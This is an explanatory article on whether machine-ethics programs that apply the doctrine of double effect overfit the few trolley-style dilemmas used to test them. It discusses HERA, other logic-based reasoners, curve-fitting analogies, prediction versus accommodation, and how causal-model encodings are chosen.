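# Overfitting in formal ethical reasoners tested on a few moral dilemmas

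## Formal ethical reasoners and the dilemmas they are tested on

A formal ethical reasoner is a computer program that derives moral verdicts by applying an explicit rule to a logical model of a situation. Such programs belong to machine ethics, a field in which computer scientists and philosophers try to build moral constraints into software and robots. The designer supplies the rule, for instance a principle from moral philosophy expressed in logical notation, and the encoding, a hand-written model of the particular case with its variables, causal links, utilities and intentions. The program then computes whether the rule permits or forbids an action.

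To show that a reasoner works, designers commonly run it on a few famous dilemmas, many of them about runaway trolleys, and check its verdicts against the ones they expect. They know the expected verdicts before they write the encodings. A reasoner built this way may overfit: it may match the known cases because its designer had enough freedom to make it match, and then do badly on cases that nobody had in mind.

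### The doctrine of double effect

Several groups have chosen the same rule for their programs, the doctrine of double effect. It applies to actions that have both a good and a bad effect. An agent may accept harm as a side effect of a proportionate good, but may not intend the harm or use it as a means to that good. Philosophers usually trace the idea to Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defence, and Philippa Foot revived it in 1967 in the paper that also introduced the trolley. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, give it four conditions, all of which an action must satisfy:

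1. Nature of the act: the action itself is morally good or indifferent.
2. Means and end: the agent does not reach the good effect by means of the bad one.
3. Right intention: the agent intends only the good effect, and the bad effect is at most an unintended side effect.
4. Proportionality: the good effect is at least equivalent to the bad effect.

The first condition concerns the act itself, regardless of its consequences. Berreby and colleagues hold that pushing somebody, unlike stealing or lying, is not wrong in itself, so even pushing somebody off a bridge can meet this condition.

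The second and third conditions are distinct but easy to confuse, because an agent who uses harm as a means ordinarily intends it. An agent can also intend a harm that isn't a means to the good effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, imagine two self-driving cars, each of which must hit either a human or a dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Both cars hit the dog, with the same causes and the same outcome, but only the car without that intention complies with the doctrine. A program that applies the doctrine therefore needs the agent's intentions as a separate input.

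Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add a further clause requiring the agent to wish, when there are bad effects, that the situation were different and that it did not have to act. They leave this clause out of their formal version because it involves subjunctive reasoning that is hard to compute.

### Switch, footbridge and loop

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track. A bystander can throw a switch that turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people surveyed think the bystander may throw the switch. The doctrine also permits this, because turning the trolley away saves the five, and they would also survive if the side track were empty.

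In the footbridge case, one death would again save five, but there is no switch. The bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a heavy stranger and can stop the trolley only by pushing the stranger into its path. Most respondents judge this impermissible. The doctrine again gives the same verdict, because the collision with the stranger is the means of saving the five. A rule that only counts lives gives the same answer in both cases, so the pair seems to support the doctrine. But such dilemmas may not have a correct answer. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, treat them as textbook cases in which no truly right answer is available.

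The loop case, which Judith Jarvis Thomson devised in the 1980s, is a problem for the doctrine. The side track now loops back to the main track, so a trolley turned onto it would kill the five from the other side if the body of one large person on the loop did not stop it. The five survive only because the trolley hits that person. This looks like harm as a means, so the doctrine in its usual form forbids turning the trolley. Many people nevertheless think the bystander may turn it, though opinion is less settled than on the other two cases. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord refer to a switching case of this sort, the third in a set of trolley problems that Marc Hauser and colleagues gave to many participants, and report that most philosophers consider the action permissible even though harm serves as a means. Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect for such cases, which allows the action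 as long as the agent does not explicitly intend the harm.

### The switch case as a causal model

To apply the doctrine, a program must distinguish causes from side effects. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) does this using the causal models of Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern. HERA, short for hybrid ethical reasoning agents, is a software library that runs on IMMANUEL, a robot that explains its verdicts to people.

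All variables in a HERA model are Boolean: each is either true or false. Action variables stand for what the agent can do, and every option makes exactly one of them true. Consequence variables stand for what may follow. Each consequence variable has a structural equation, a formula that fixes its value from the values of other variables. The equations may not run in a circle, so the program can work out first the consequences that depend on actions alone, then those that depend on these, and so on. For the switch case the model has two actions, a₁ (throw the switch) and a₂ (refrain), and two consequences, c₁ (the one person dies) and c₂ (the five die). With ¬ for "not", the rest of the model reads:

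- Equations: c₁ := a₁ and c₂ := ¬a₁
- Utilities: u(c₁) = −1, u(c₂) = −5, u(¬c₁) = 1, u(¬c₂) = 5
- Intentions for a₁: {a₁, ¬c₂}

If the bystander throws the switch, c₁ is true and c₂ is false. The agent intends the action and the survival of the five. HERA requires an agent's intentions to be consistent and to include the action, and the action must causally influence every intended consequence. The designer specifies the intentions by hand within those limits.

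An intervention forces a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation and leaving the other equations in place. In a given option, y is a but-for cause of φ, written y ⇝ φ, if both are true and an intervention that makes y false also makes φ false. Throwing the switch is a but-for cause of the one death, because forcing a₁ to be false makes c₁ false. It is also a but-for cause of the rescue, because forcing a₁ to be false makes c₂ true. The death of the one is not a but-for cause of the rescue, because c₂ stays false when c₁ is forced to be false and a₁ stays true. The five would still live if the person on the side track lived too, which is how the model represents the death as a side effect.

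HERA permits an action a under the doctrine of double effect if five conditions hold:

1. The act is good or indifferent: u(a) ≥ 0.
2. The agent intends no negative consequence: if the agent intends c, then u(c) ≥ 0.
3. The agent intends some positive consequence: for at least one intended c, u(c) > 0.
4. No negative consequence is a means to a positive one: there are no cᵢ and cⱼ such that cᵢ ⇝ cⱼ, u(cᵢ) < 0 and u(cⱼ) > 0.
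5. The good outweighs the bad: the utilities of the direct consequences of a, those of which a is a but-for cause, add up to more than zero.

Throwing the switch passes conditions 2 and 3 because the agent intends ¬c₂, which has utility 5, and does not intend c₁. It passes condition 4 because c₁ is not a but-for cause of ¬c₂, and condition 5 because the utilities sum to −1 + 5 = 4. Condition 1 depends on u(a₁). Lindner and colleagues don't assign u(a₁) a number in this model, but any value of zero or more satisfies the condition.

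The definition of a direct consequence mentions only variables. Taken literally, it makes c₁ the only direct consequence of throwing the switch, so the sum is −1 and condition 5 fails. The published verdict, "permissible", requires counting negated variables such as ¬c₂ as well. Lindner and colleagues surely meant to include them, because they refer elsewhere to "consequences and their negations".

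The same paper runs two more dilemmas, including one in which the action violates condition 4. An eldercare robot falsely tells Mr. Smith, who will not exercise, that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The lie gives him a false belief (utility −1), which motivates him to exercise, and the exercise produces health (utility 5). Setting the false-belief variable to false by intervention also removes the health benefit. The false belief is therefore a negative means to a positive end, so HERA forbids the lie.

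In the other dilemma, an overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the biggest person overboard. HERA permits this. The biggest person would drown with the others if the boat sank, so he still dies when an intervention makes the throwing false. The throwing is therefore not a but-for cause of his death. Lindner and colleagues concede that the verdict at first seems to contradict the fourth condition.

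HERA also contains a utilitarian principle, which permits an action if no alternative has a higher total utility, and a Pareto principle, which permits any option that no other option dominates. The utilitarian principle favours acting over refraining in all three dilemmas. The Pareto principle permits both options in the switch and lying cases, but only the throwing in the boat case. Lindner and colleagues write that they chose their three principles because these lead to different evaluations of the three dilemmas. The cases therefore show how the principles differ, and the paper does not score the doctrine against expected verdicts. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about inaction. Its results table marks the doctrine "not applicable" to refraining, which has no direct consequences in these models, but its text describes refraining as permissible in the switch and lying cases.

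A fourth example, Cake or Death, concerns a robot that does not know whether baking a cake is morally good or whether killing three people is. HERA represents this uncertainty with four models, one for each combination of values, and initially gives each a probability of 0.25. If the robot sees people praise a cake and then condemn a death, its degree of belief becomes 0.80 that the doctrine permits baking and 0.20 that it permits killing. The example tests how the robot updates its beliefs about value, since no one doubts the expected verdict.

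### Other reasoners that apply the doctrine

Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had modelled trolley cases ten years earlier in logic programming, where a designer writes facts and if-then rules and the computer derives what follows from them. According to Berreby and colleagues, the 2007 program first rules out actions that break a moral constraint, then discards the remaining actions that have worse consequences. They object that the encoding already contains the answer. One rule labels the death in the footbridge case an intentional killing, another labels the death in the switch case an unintentional one, and the constraint forbids anything labelled an intentional killing. The criticism comes from a rival group, but the lines of code they reproduce support it. In later work, according to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, Pereira and Saptawijaya use counterfactuals, statements about what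 would have happened otherwise, to decide whether the bad effect is a means.

Berreby and colleagues designed their program to work out for itself whether the harm is a means. They use answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of conclusions that satisfy all the rules, together with an event calculus, which tracks how events make facts start or cease to hold. Their train moves one section of track at a time. Five people are on section 4 of the main track, one person is on section 3 of the side track, and an onlooker stands on the bridge. An event counts as undesirable if it violates a right, as a crash does when it ends a life. The program forbids an action if one of its undesirable consequences prevents another undesirable event. This rule forbids pushing the onlooker, because the crash into the onlooker prevents the crash into the five. It does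 not forbid switching the train to the side track, because the switching itself prevents the crash into the five and the death on the side track prevents nothing. A single set of rules covers both means and intention, on the assumption that to use an event as a means is to intend it.

Berreby and colleagues define causation differently from HERA. In one example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready to shatter it if she does not. Suzy breaks the bottle, but her throw is not a but-for cause because the bottle would have broken anyway. Berreby and colleagues therefore identify causes by following the chain of events that actually occurred. HERA's boat dilemma has the same structure, since the sinking of the boat would have killed the man anyway. A program that follows the actual chain would count the throwing as a cause of his death.

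Govindarajulu and Bringsjord work in a modal event calculus, which adds to the event calculus operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. To test whether the bad effect is a means to the good one, their program removes every formula that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still follows. If the stranger from the bridge is removed, the trolley kills the people on the track, but the rescue still succeeds if the person on the side track is removed. They place two people in danger instead of five, noting that the exact number does not matter as long as it is more than one. In their simulations, only the clause on means distinguishes the two scenarios; the clauses on the act, the utilities and the intentions do not. They call their definition of a means "far from perfect" but keep it as a first version that suffices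 for simulating the experimental scenarios.

Bonnemains and colleagues reduce the doctrine of double effect to three rules: the decision must be good or neutral in itself, negative facts must be neither an end nor a means, and negative facts must be proportional to the positive ones. Their model does not represent intentions, so they assume the agent never wishes for anything negative. In the footbridge dilemma, the model returns "unacceptable" for both options. Pushing breaks the first two rules, and doing nothing breaks the third because five deaths are out of proportion to the one life saved.

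Bonnemains and colleagues also invented a case. A military drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory when a missile flies towards a supply shed near civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but leaves the launcher intact, or it can continue towards the launcher and let the civilians come to harm. The model forbids the first option because the drone's destruction is a means of saving the civilians. The researchers ask whether one shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger. Whether the model permits the second option depends on the criterion used to compare sets of facts. They report that they "designed and refined" their frameworks with the help of various dilemmas, including the drone case.

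The systems also differ in how much good an action must do to outweigh its harm. Berreby and colleagues forbid an action only if it harms more people than it benefits, so trading one life for another passes this test. That trade fails in HERA, which requires the good and harm to sum to more than zero, and in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system, which requires net utility above some positive threshold. The difference does not appear in the standard switch case, where five lives are weighed against one.

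### Test cases, system by system

The cases and the verdicts under the doctrine are these:

| System | Method | Cases | Verdicts under the doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERA (Lindner and colleagues) | Boolean causal models with but-for causes | Switch, boat, lying; Cake or Death for uncertain values | Permits switching and throwing the man overboard; forbids lying; Cake or Death varies with the values |
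| Pereira and Saptawijaya | Logic programming, later with counterfactuals | Switch and footbridge at least, as Berreby and colleagues describe the 2007 program | Permits switching; forbids pushing |
| Berreby and colleagues | Answer set programming with an event calculus | Switch, footbridge, and switch with the numbers reversed | Permits switching; forbids pushing; forbids switching when more people would die |
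| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Modal event calculus | Switch and footbridge, two of the 19 problems in Hauser's set | Permits switching; forbids pushing |
| Bonnemains and colleagues | Facts, decisions and events, with a temporal operator for means | Footbridge; drone | Footbridge: forbids both options. Drone: forbids self-sacrifice; the verdict on pursuing the goal depends on the criterion |

The switch and footbridge cases each appear in four of the five rows. HERA's 2017 paper omits the footbridge, the most famous case in which the doctrine and utilitarianism disagree. Lindner and colleagues, Berreby and colleagues, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, and Bonnemains and colleagues all omit the loop case, where the doctrine conflicts with many people's judgement. Hauser's set includes the loop case, or one very like it, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulate only the first two of the four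 problems that Hauser and colleagues describe in detail.

Two surveys from 2020 suggest that such suites were normal for the field. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, says that simulating dilemmas is the most popular way to evaluate a system, and that the trolley problem is the most popular dilemma. The other common dilemmas he lists are Cake or Death and the lying robot, which are also in HERA's suite, and the burning room. In the burning room, a robot must decide whether to risk its own destruction to rescue an object, without knowing how much the object is worth to its owner. Nallur grants that this set of dilemmas may reflect the biases of the technologists who use it, but he expects the practice to continue because he sees no other objective test.

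In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 48 systems and found that over half had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The field had no benchmarks and no consensus on what the correct output is. They did not count every run on a dilemma as a test, and classified the evaluation of HERA and of the work of Bonnemains and colleagues as "none". They classified that of Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2007 program as "face validity", their term for a report that a few example results are as expected. They credited Govindarajulu and Bringsjord with a logical proof, but such a proof establishes only that the verdict follows from the rule and the encoding.

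There is little evidence for more recent years. In *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025) outline a framework that combines logic with probabilities, and they still illustrate it with a self-driving car facing a trolley-like choice between two routes. Their four scenarios range from empty roads to a choice between children and adults. The first two have a stated answer, while the other two, one of which sets three pedestrians against two, end in open questions. The framework is conceptual and does not implement the doctrine of double effect, so the paper shows that the trolley problem was still used as an illustration in 2025, but not how often designers still use it as a test.

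## What overfitting means when the designer writes both the rule and the inputs

Overfitting means fitting known data so flexibly that success on them shows little about new data. The idea comes from statistics, where the usual example is a curve drawn through measurements. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, uses this example to argue that parts of philosophy suffer from the same fault. A scientist measures a quantity y at several values of x and looks for an equation that links the two. If there are n measurements, no two of them at the same x, then some polynomial with n coefficients passes exactly through all of them:

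y = a₁xⁿ⁻¹ + a₂xⁿ⁻² + … + aₙ₋₁x + aₙ

The coefficients are free parameters, which the scientist can set to fit the data. Their number is the model's degrees of freedom. Some measurements will contain errors, and the curve passes through those too. When new measurements come in, the curve almost certainly misses them. A longer polynomial can restore the perfect fit, but the new curve may look quite different from the old one, and it won't fit the next measurements either.

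A single error in the data can make a model that fits every point predict badly. Suppose that y always equals x, and that a scientist measures y at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 but misreads the third value as 4. The readings are then 1, 2, 4 and 4. The polynomial y = x − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4)/2, which has four coefficients, fits them perfectly, but at x = 5 and x = 6 it gives −1 and −14 instead of 5 and 6. The least-squares line, y = 1.1x, misses all four readings but gives 5.5 and 6.6 at those points. The misread value is also the farthest from the line, which gives the scientist a reason to measure it again.

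Williamson cares most about this last advantage. He borrows the term "error-fragile" from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg for methods in which a single error can have disastrous effects. Scientists who abandoned a theory for good at the first reported counterexample would sooner or later abandon a true one because of a mistaken report. He thinks many philosophers come uncomfortably close to this when they let a verdict on an imaginary case refute a theory. Taking more care would not help much, because some mistaken verdicts come from mental shortcuts that all humans share. Making the theory more flexible doesn't help either, because it then fits the mistake, as the polynomial fitted the misreading. Williamson prefers simple theories that fit the data a little loosely, so that wrong data points stand out.

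The number of free parameters is only a rough measure of flexibility. A sine wave has three (amplitude, frequency and phase), one fewer than a cubic polynomial, yet Williamson notes that it can fit all sorts of data if its frequency is high enough. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, a survey of the debate about prediction in science, point out that even a long polynomial has only one free parameter if someone fixes the other coefficients beforehand. According to *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection*, weighing simplicity against fit works only among models that one has some reason, independent of the data at hand, to consider. A finished ethical reasoner likewise has no free parameters, because its designer has set them all, and a reader sees only the chosen values.

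Sometimes an extra parameter is a real improvement. Williamson's example is modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, which made great progress after Saul Kripke added possible worlds to its models around 1960. Adding intentions to models of double effect is a similar improvement. Without them, no program could distinguish the self-driving car that intends to hit a dog from the one that hits a dog without intending to.

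### Freedom in the rule and in the encoding

In a formal ethical reasoner, a free parameter is anything the designer can set in more than one defensible way, whether or not it is a number. Some belong to the rule, such as the definition of a cause or the margin by which the good must exceed the harm, and changing one of these can affect every case in the suite. Others belong to the encodings, and the designer can set these differently for each case.

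A scientist fitting a curve can change only the coefficients, because the measurements supply x and y. The designer of an ethical reasoner also writes x, by turning a story about a trolley into the variables and equations from which the program computes a verdict. This is like letting the scientist slide each data point left or right until it lies on the curve. Even the fixed line y = x would then fit any readings, because each point could move to the x value that equals its y value. The reasoner as a whole can therefore overfit even if its rule is simple, rigid and centuries old.

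Machine learning researchers call the extreme case shattering. A family of models shatters a set of data points if, for every way of labelling the points, some model in the family reproduces the labels. The same idea applies to a reasoner with a fixed rule when each case has several allowed encodings, meaning encodings that the designer could defend. If a suite has n cases and each receives the verdict "permissible" or "forbidden", there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of verdicts. The allowed encodings shatter the suite if, for every pattern, some choice of encodings makes the rule produce it.

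Suppose the designer may encode each case separately, and every case has one allowed encoding that leads to "permissible" and another that leads to "forbidden". The encodings then shatter the suite, meaning that the designer can get any combination of verdicts through the choice of encodings alone. Adding more cases of this sort doesn't prevent overfitting, because the designer also chooses the encoding of each new case. By contrast, a polynomial with four coefficients will usually miss a fifth data point.

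Berreby and colleagues criticise the hand-written labels in Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2007 program, which mark a death as intentional or unintentional. If a designer could give either label to the death in the switch case and to the death in the footbridge case, there would be four ways to label the pair, and because the program forbids intentional killings, these would produce all four patterns of verdicts. Few people would defend all four, so the example does not prove that defensible encodings shatter the pair. But only an argument for the chosen labels could rule out the other three patterns, and the program contains no such argument. Causal models don't use these labels, but the designer's description of the action and the means can have the same effect on these two cases.

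A match on a shattered suite is no evidence for the rule if the designer revises the encodings until the verdicts agree. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely when the first is true than when the second is, and here the match is certain whether the rule is good or bad. If an independent argument singles out one encoding for each case, the others are no longer defensible, and a match using the singled-out encodings can be some evidence for the rule.

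Designers can give up much of their freedom by adopting conventions that apply to every case, such as giving every death the same utility. Suppose c two-way choices remain open, each applies to the whole suite, and together they determine the encodings. Then there are at most 2ᶜ sets of encodings, and so at most 2ᶜ patterns of verdicts. With three open choices and ten cases, the designer can reach at most 8 of the 1,024 possible patterns, whereas encoding each case separately might have reached all of them. The encodings cannot shatter a suite that has more cases than open choices.

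This works only if the conventions determine the encodings. A convention such as "include every relevant event" leaves the designer to decide in each case which events are relevant. Designers can also shape a convention around the cases they know, for example by treating a push on a person differently from a push on a vehicle. Williamson similarly warns that an unnecessary feature in a biological model could tilt the result towards the answer the modeller wants. A convention therefore needs some support apart from the verdicts it helps to produce.

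### Overfitting in moral philosophy

Philosophers were fitting moral principles to verdicts long before anyone wrote programs to do so. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers argues that normative ethics, the study of which actions are right and wrong, risks overfitting just as statistics does. Powers distinguishes moral laws, which help to make actions right or wrong, from moral models, which take the descriptive facts of a case and predict the moral facts. Like many scientific models, a moral model can be simplified or even false and still be useful. Powers writes about philosophers, but a formal ethical reasoner fits the description of a moral model very well.

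Ethicists usually have some input-output pairs in mind before they build a model. For example, they hope that any model will forbid a doctor to kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five others. Powers doesn't object to fitting a model to such a pair. The problem arises when ethicists add parameters with no other support to accommodate further verdicts. Kant, for instance, taught that one must always treat humanity in any person as an end and never merely as a means, but he also held that the husband is superior to the wife. The principle doesn't mention gender, and Powers treats the claim about husbands as an extra parameter that makes the model agree with what people around Kant took for granted. Powers is describing the resulting model and does not claim that Kant reasoned this way.

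Powers finds four faults in overfitted moral models:

1. They encourage ad hoc choices, and then earn too much credit for agreeing with data that they could easily accommodate.
2. They can model anything, so they suggest connections between the facts and the verdicts where there may be none.
3. They predict badly or not at all. With the extra parameter, the Kantian model also approves of unequal incomes and of inequality in public life.
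4. They do not help to separate good data from bad, because they accommodate a false verdict as easily as a true one.

Formal reasoners can have all of these faults, but the third differs when the ad hoc choice is in an encoding. Kant's extra parameter affects other cases, where a critic may notice the consequences, whereas an ad hoc choice in encoding the footbridge case affects only that case. The reasoner makes no prediction about the next dilemma until someone encodes it.

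The literature on the trolley problem is Powers's clearest example of a practice that can lead to overfitting. Philosophers propose a principle, find a case in which it gives the wrong verdict, and revise or replace it. The index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm lists 25 cases under "trolley problem", many of them with variations. Powers thinks that the risk of overfitting grows with the number of cases. It does if philosophers add a parameter for each case the principle gets wrong, as Powers suspects they do, but if they leave the principle unchanged, more cases make overfitting less likely, just as more measurements do when fitting a curve with a fixed number of coefficients.

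### Faults that resemble overfitting

A reasoner may also fail because its rule is wrong. A rule that only counts lives permits the bystander to push the stranger off the footbridge. If that verdict is mistaken, the rule visibly fails on a famous case, which is not overfitting. An overfitted reasoner may contain a correct rule, but its match with the suite gives little reason to think the rule is correct.

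Programming errors differ from overfitting because they make the program compute something other than what the designer meant. HERA's published definition of a direct consequence contains a similar mistake, since it leaves out negated variables. One can find such errors by comparing the program with its specification, without deciding whether its verdicts are morally correct.

Sometimes the expected verdict is false, like the scientist's misread value. In the loop case, the doctrine conflicts with many people's judgement, and either may be mistaken. An expected verdict can be false without any overfitting, but if the encoding is flexible enough, the designer can reproduce it without noticing that anything is wrong.

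A rule may also be meant for only one domain. Powers discusses Kamm's Tractor Case, in which a trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading for five people, and turning the trolley would kill one person whose body would stop the tractor. A model of harming one to save many may give a bad verdict here. Powers suggests that the mistake may be applying the model to this case, and that philosophers should fit their models mainly to cases that a simple rule can generate. Powers gives no exact test of when such a rule is too complex, so a designer could declare a case outside the rule's domain after the reasoner has failed on it. A designer who states the domain beforehand makes a narrower but honest claim that others can test within that domain.

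### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science distinguish accommodation from prediction. A theory accommodates data if its author used them to build it, and it predicts data that the author did not use. On this definition, a theory can predict a fact that was already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the example of an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Einstein knew about it but, according to the philosopher Elie Zahar, did not use it to build his theory of relativity.

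Philosophers disagree about whether a theory gains more support from predicting data than from accommodating data already known. John Maynard Keynes thought that the special value of prediction was imaginary. He held that a hypothesis proposed before seeing the data usually has other grounds in its favour, and that these grounds, together with the data, give it its weight. Colin Howson offered a counterexample to the view that accommodated data never support a theory. Somebody draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and concludes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The draws support this hypothesis very well, even though it was based on them.

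Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. In one of their examples, recounted by Douglas and Magnus, Marsha measures her desk with a tape at about 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She has accommodated her only measurement and done nothing wrong. Overfitting becomes a real danger with more complicated models, and an overfitted model tends to predict new data badly. A successful prediction is therefore a sign that the theorist did not overfit.

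For curves, statisticians have a more direct safeguard in the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for each free parameter and so shows whether an improvement in fit justifies adding another. According to Douglas and Magnus, Hitchcock and Sober hold that prediction has no further value once we know that a model satisfies the criterion. Douglas and Magnus disagree, because the criterion rests on assumptions that it can't be used to check and requires someone to sort the models into families first. There is also no such criterion for theories whose parameters nobody can count, and for these Douglas and Magnus regard prediction as a crucial guard against overfitting.

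Formal ethical reasoners are in the same position as these theories. The Akaike criterion requires a parameter count and a probability for the data under each model, and a suite of trolley cases provides neither. A designer who has fitted a reasoner to the expected verdicts therefore cannot use a formula to rule out overfitting. The designer can restrict the choice of encodings, or test the reasoner on verdicts that were not used to build it.

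### The argument and its premises

The argument against relying on familiar dilemmas has three premises:

1. The designer knew the expected verdicts before writing the encodings.
2. For at least some cases, several encodings were defensible, and they led to different verdicts.
3. The designer's choice among these encodings could respond to the expected verdicts.

It concludes that a match with the expected verdicts is weak evidence that the rule is correct.

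The first premise is hard to deny for the switch and footbridge cases, since anyone who writes a program about them knows the usual verdicts. But a designer can know a verdict without fitting the model to it. Some published results suggest that designers did not simply adjust their models until the verdicts looked right. HERA permits the crew to throw the biggest passenger overboard, and the model of Bonnemains and colleagues forbids a drone to sacrifice itself for civilians. Designers who cared only about agreement would have removed such verdicts. However, Bonnemains and colleagues also report refining their frameworks using their dilemmas, so their work is evidence both for and against this kind of adjustment.

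The second premise needs checking case by case, because many free parameters make no difference to the verdict. In HERA's model of the switch case, for example, the doctrine permits throwing the switch if that action has any utility of zero or more, so the choice among those values cannot have produced the match. If all defensible encodings of a case lead to the expected verdict, the match on that case counts as evidence even though the designer knew the verdict. This test depends on which encodings are defensible. A designer may reject an encoding because it misdescribes the case, but needs a reason for saying so other than the verdict it leads to.

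The third premise can hold even if the designer is honest. A designer whose program returns an unexpected verdict looks for a mistake in the encoding, and may well find one, but stops looking once the program returns the expected verdict. Even if every correction is justified, mistakes that happen to produce the expected verdict are more likely to remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related point Peter Lipton made about science, that scientists who adjust a theory to accommodate a result may think the adjustment fits the theory well when their colleagues can see that it does not. The third premise fails if the person who writes the encodings does not know the expected verdicts.

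How strongly these premises support the conclusion depends on how much freedom the designer had. Deborah Mayo points out that a match can be certain "no matter what" in two senses. It may be certain whatever the data are, or certain whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose a teacher calculates the average test score of a class and then proposes that this is the class's average. A hypothesis made this way would fit any set of scores, but it could not fit them if it were false, so the scores support it. On a shattered suite, however, the designer could have matched any set of expected verdicts, even with a false rule. If binding conventions allow the designer to produce only a few patterns of verdicts, a false rule has a real chance of failing, and a match is better evidence.

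Even on a shattered suite, where the designer could have fit any set of verdicts, a match shows that at least one formal version of the rule, with at least one set of encodings, agrees with the expected verdicts. This would refute the claim that no formal version of the doctrine could separate the switch case from the footbridge case. But it gives no reason to prefer the doctrine to another rule that someone could fit to the same verdicts.

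### An old rule that nobody tuned

A defender of these programs may object that the doctrine of double effect is centuries old, and that the programmers adopted it from people who had not tuned it to trolley cases. The best support for this objection is John Worrall's account of prediction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it. For Worrall, data support the core of a theory if they follow naturally from it, however long people have known them. The planets, for example, sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. This follows from Copernicus's central idea, that the earth and the planets circle the sun, because the moving earth periodically passes other planets. Ptolemy's astronomy had to add epicycles, small extra circles, and adjust them to fit. The backward motion therefore supports Copernicus's idea, although astronomers had observed it long before him. Similarly,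 the footbridge verdict would support the doctrine if it followed from the doctrine and a natural encoding of the case.

However, an encoding may be more like an epicycle. Worrall holds that data used to set a free parameter do not by themselves support the core of the theory. For example, physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the light and dark bands it produces in an experiment. The bands then support the wave theory with that wavelength, but only if the wave theory has independent support. Similarly, if a designer uses the footbridge verdict to decide what counts as the means, the verdict supports that encoding only for someone who already has reason to accept the doctrine.

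The tradition also doesn't settle exactly which rule to program, as the differences between the published systems show. Philosophers have revised the doctrine in response to trolley cases, as Kamm did with her doctrine of triple effect. The long tradition may still be a good reason to believe the doctrine, but the program's match with two or three famous cases adds little to that reason.

### Whether there is anything to generalise to

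The other objection is that moral verdicts have no independent truth. The scientist's curve can fail because y has a true value at x = 5. If the next dilemma has no true answer, it is unclear what it would mean for a reasoner to get it wrong. Powers assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts and that they mostly do not depend on what anyone thinks. Powers does so for simplicity and doubts that the argument strictly needs the assumption, but does not work out a version without it.

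For programs, at least, the argument does not depend on moral realism. Overfitting requires only a standard that applies beyond the test suite, and people's judgements can provide one. Suppose a hospital wants a robot that decides as its ethics committee would. If the robot matches the committee on five familiar cases but disagrees with it on most of the next five, it has failed by the hospital's standard, whether or not there are moral facts. A designer who would accept any verdict on a new case has no such standard and so cannot overfit, but matching the old cases did not test that designer's program either.

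The objection does show that testing is harder in ethics than in science. Without moral facts, a "false" expected verdict can only mean something like one the judges would withdraw on reflection, which may be hard to tell from ordinary disagreement. Even if there are moral facts, people may not know them. Powers observes that a forecaster who predicts clouds can look at the sky, but it is often unclear whether a moral model has given a bad answer. Powers also doubts that ethicists have enough good data to set some aside for testing. People may also change their minds when they see a program's verdict and the reasons for it. That may be a sensible way to reach a moral view, but a test of the program has to use the judgements they made beforehand.

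## Choosing the variables and equations of the causal model

The argument against relying on familiar dilemmas applies only when several encodings of a case are defensible and lead to different verdicts. Causal models allow this because a program can find causes only among the events its designer represented as variables.

Claims about actual causation concern particular events, unlike general claims such as that smoking causes cancer. In their review of Joseph Halpern's book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour describe theories of actual causation as guides to which events cause which others when almost everything else is known. The designer of an ethical reasoner is in this position with a trolley story, because the designer is told what will happen under each option but must still decide how to divide the events into variables.

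### Two models of a broken bottle

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, uses a story about two rock throwers to show how much depends on the choice of variables. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later if hers had not. Most people say that Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the bottle to shatter.

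The simplest model has three Boolean variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters). Its only equation is BS := ST ∨ BT, where ∨ means "or". Suzy and Billy have the same role in this model, so any definition of causation that depends only on the model must treat their throws alike. Neither throw is a cause under HERA's but-for test, because the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. Both throws are causes under the definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl.

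To find a hidden dependence, the Halpern-Pearl definition lets us hold some of the other variables fixed, even at values they did not actually have, and check whether the effect now changes with the candidate cause. For example, if Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have shattered only if Suzy threw. As a safeguard, with the candidate cause in place, the effect must still occur when any of the fixed variables are released and when any variables on the path from cause to effect return to their actual values.

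Halpern's better model adds two variables, SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and BH (Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is intact). With ∧ for "and", the equations are:

- SH := ST
- BH := BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS := SH ∨ BH

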